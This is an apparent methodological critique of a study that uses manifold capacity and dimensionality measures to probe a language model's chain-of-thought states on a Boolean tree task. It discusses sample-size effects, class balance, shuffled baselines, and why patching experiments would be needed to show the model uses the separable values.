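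Capacity is also sensitive to exceptions, because it requires a boundary that separates all 256 states, while a probe with 95% accuracy can misclassify a dozen of them. If two tight, well-separated clusters contained a single state with the wrong label, N* would rise from about one half to several dimensions, and capacity would fall by roughly a factor of ten. A few unusual expressions could therefore account for much of a drop in capacity while barely changing the probe's accuracy.

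The idea of readiness makes more sense for brains, where each neuron receives input from only some of the others. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* points out that capacity does not measure how well an optimal decoder with access to every neuron would perform. A transformer layer has access to every coordinate, and its trained weights can give a small feature a large weight, so low capacity doesn't show that the next layer can't use the information.

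### About ten dimensions

Polo and colleagues argue that the model keeps only a few values separable at a time to save space in the residual stream. As evidence, they estimated the dimensionality of the states in two ways, and both estimates stayed at around ten throughout the chain of thought. One, TwoNN, compares each state's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The other is the participation ratio:

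PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances along the principal components. If ten directions had equal variance and the rest had none, it would be exactly 10.

States can have a participation ratio of about ten without lying in a ten-dimensional subspace. If their variance is 1 in ten directions and 0.0001 in each of the other 4,086, the ratio is only 10.8, but a linear probe could normally fit any labelling of 256 such states.

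The low dimensionality is also not evidence on its own that the model lacked space. Storing all 31 node values in separate directions would take 31 of 4,096 dimensions, or less than 1%, though old values might still interfere with the current calculation.

### Choices that remain without a probe

Polo and colleagues say that capacity avoids the confounding effects of probe training, and it does avoid several of them. Chou and colleagues estimate N* from 200 random vectors, solving a minimisation problem closely related to fitting a support vector machine for each one. Each problem has a unique solution, so there is no penalty to tune, stopping time to choose or random initialisation.

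The procedure still fits boundaries to labels, and it uses every label. Rescaling the coordinates also affects the result by changing which features survive a random projection. Subtracting the average state affects it too, because the boundary has to pass through the origin.

The number of examples affects the capacity most. For D unstructured points, N* is about D/2 and the capacity is about 4/D, so doubling the number of expressions to 512 would halve the baseline to 0.008. Capacities from experiments with different numbers of examples are therefore not directly comparable. Chou and colleagues advise sampling the same number of units from each recording, and choosing the numbers of units and examples from a range where small changes have little effect on the result.

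Class balance matters as well. The overall values in the Boolean task were evenly split, but the values of individual nodes need not be. For a 90% to 10% split, Candès and Sur's threshold of 0.255 dimensions per example gives an N* of about 65 for 256 random labels. The capacity would be 0.031, twice the balanced baseline, without any feature at all. (This assumes that the states share a large common component, which can take the place of the probe's constant.)

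A comparison with shuffled labels deals with both problems if it keeps the same states and class sizes. In recordings from monkeys, Chou and colleagues found that the capacity for object categories increased from one visual area to the next, while the capacity for shuffled categories did not. But the shuffled baseline can also change. In one mouse learning to classify sounds, capacity correlated with the animal's accuracy across 22 sessions at 0.76 with the real labels and −0.51 with shuffled labels. The second correlation had a p-value of 0.014, although the study's text describes it as not significant. A researcher who tracks capacity through a chain of thought should therefore recompute the shuffled baseline at every token.

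### Evidence of a feature, but not of its use

Capacity is more informative than perfect training accuracy because the directions in a random projection don't depend on the labels, so only a few weights can be fitted to the labels. If N* were 20, about half of random choices of 20 directions would separate the real classes, while random labels would be separable in 20 dimensions with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Such a result would rule out a memorised lookup as the reason for the fit.

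A high capacity would not identify the property that separates the two classes, since a surface cue can also produce one. It also would not show whether the separation carries over to other kinds of expression, because all the states come from the same dataset and none are held out. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses capacity and related measures on familiar data to look for signs that a model will fail on unfamiliar data. Checking whether those signs are reliable still requires unfamiliar data.

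Polo and colleagues' probes give more direct evidence of generalisation within the task. When the model used a node to compute its parent, the directions that separated true from false were similar across all left-hand children. They were also similar across all right-hand children, but differed from the left-hand ones. This suggests that the model applies the same rule throughout the tree. Training a probe on some nodes and testing it on others would check that directly.

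They also found that a node's direction when the model first computed it was nearly perpendicular to its direction when the model recalled it. This is weaker evidence of a change, because directions fitted to 256 examples in 4,096 dimensions are very noisy. In the simulated example with classes 6 apart, two probes trained on separate sets of 256 states would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36, even though they read the same feature.

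The evidence that the model uses these separable values comes from timing and correlation. The more the model attended to a child's earlier result, the higher the child's capacity was at that moment, with a correlation of 0.72 for direct children. Polo and colleagues take their results as support for the view that the chain of thought drives the answer rather than rationalising it afterwards. But a value could become separable at the right time without the model relying on it, and Chou and colleagues say that linking this kind of geometry to behaviour will require experiments that disturb it. Erasure is one such experiment, but patching would give a sharper test in the Boolean task. This would mean replacing a child's value with the opposite one just before the model computes the parent, then checking whether the parent's value changes exactly when the logic requires it.
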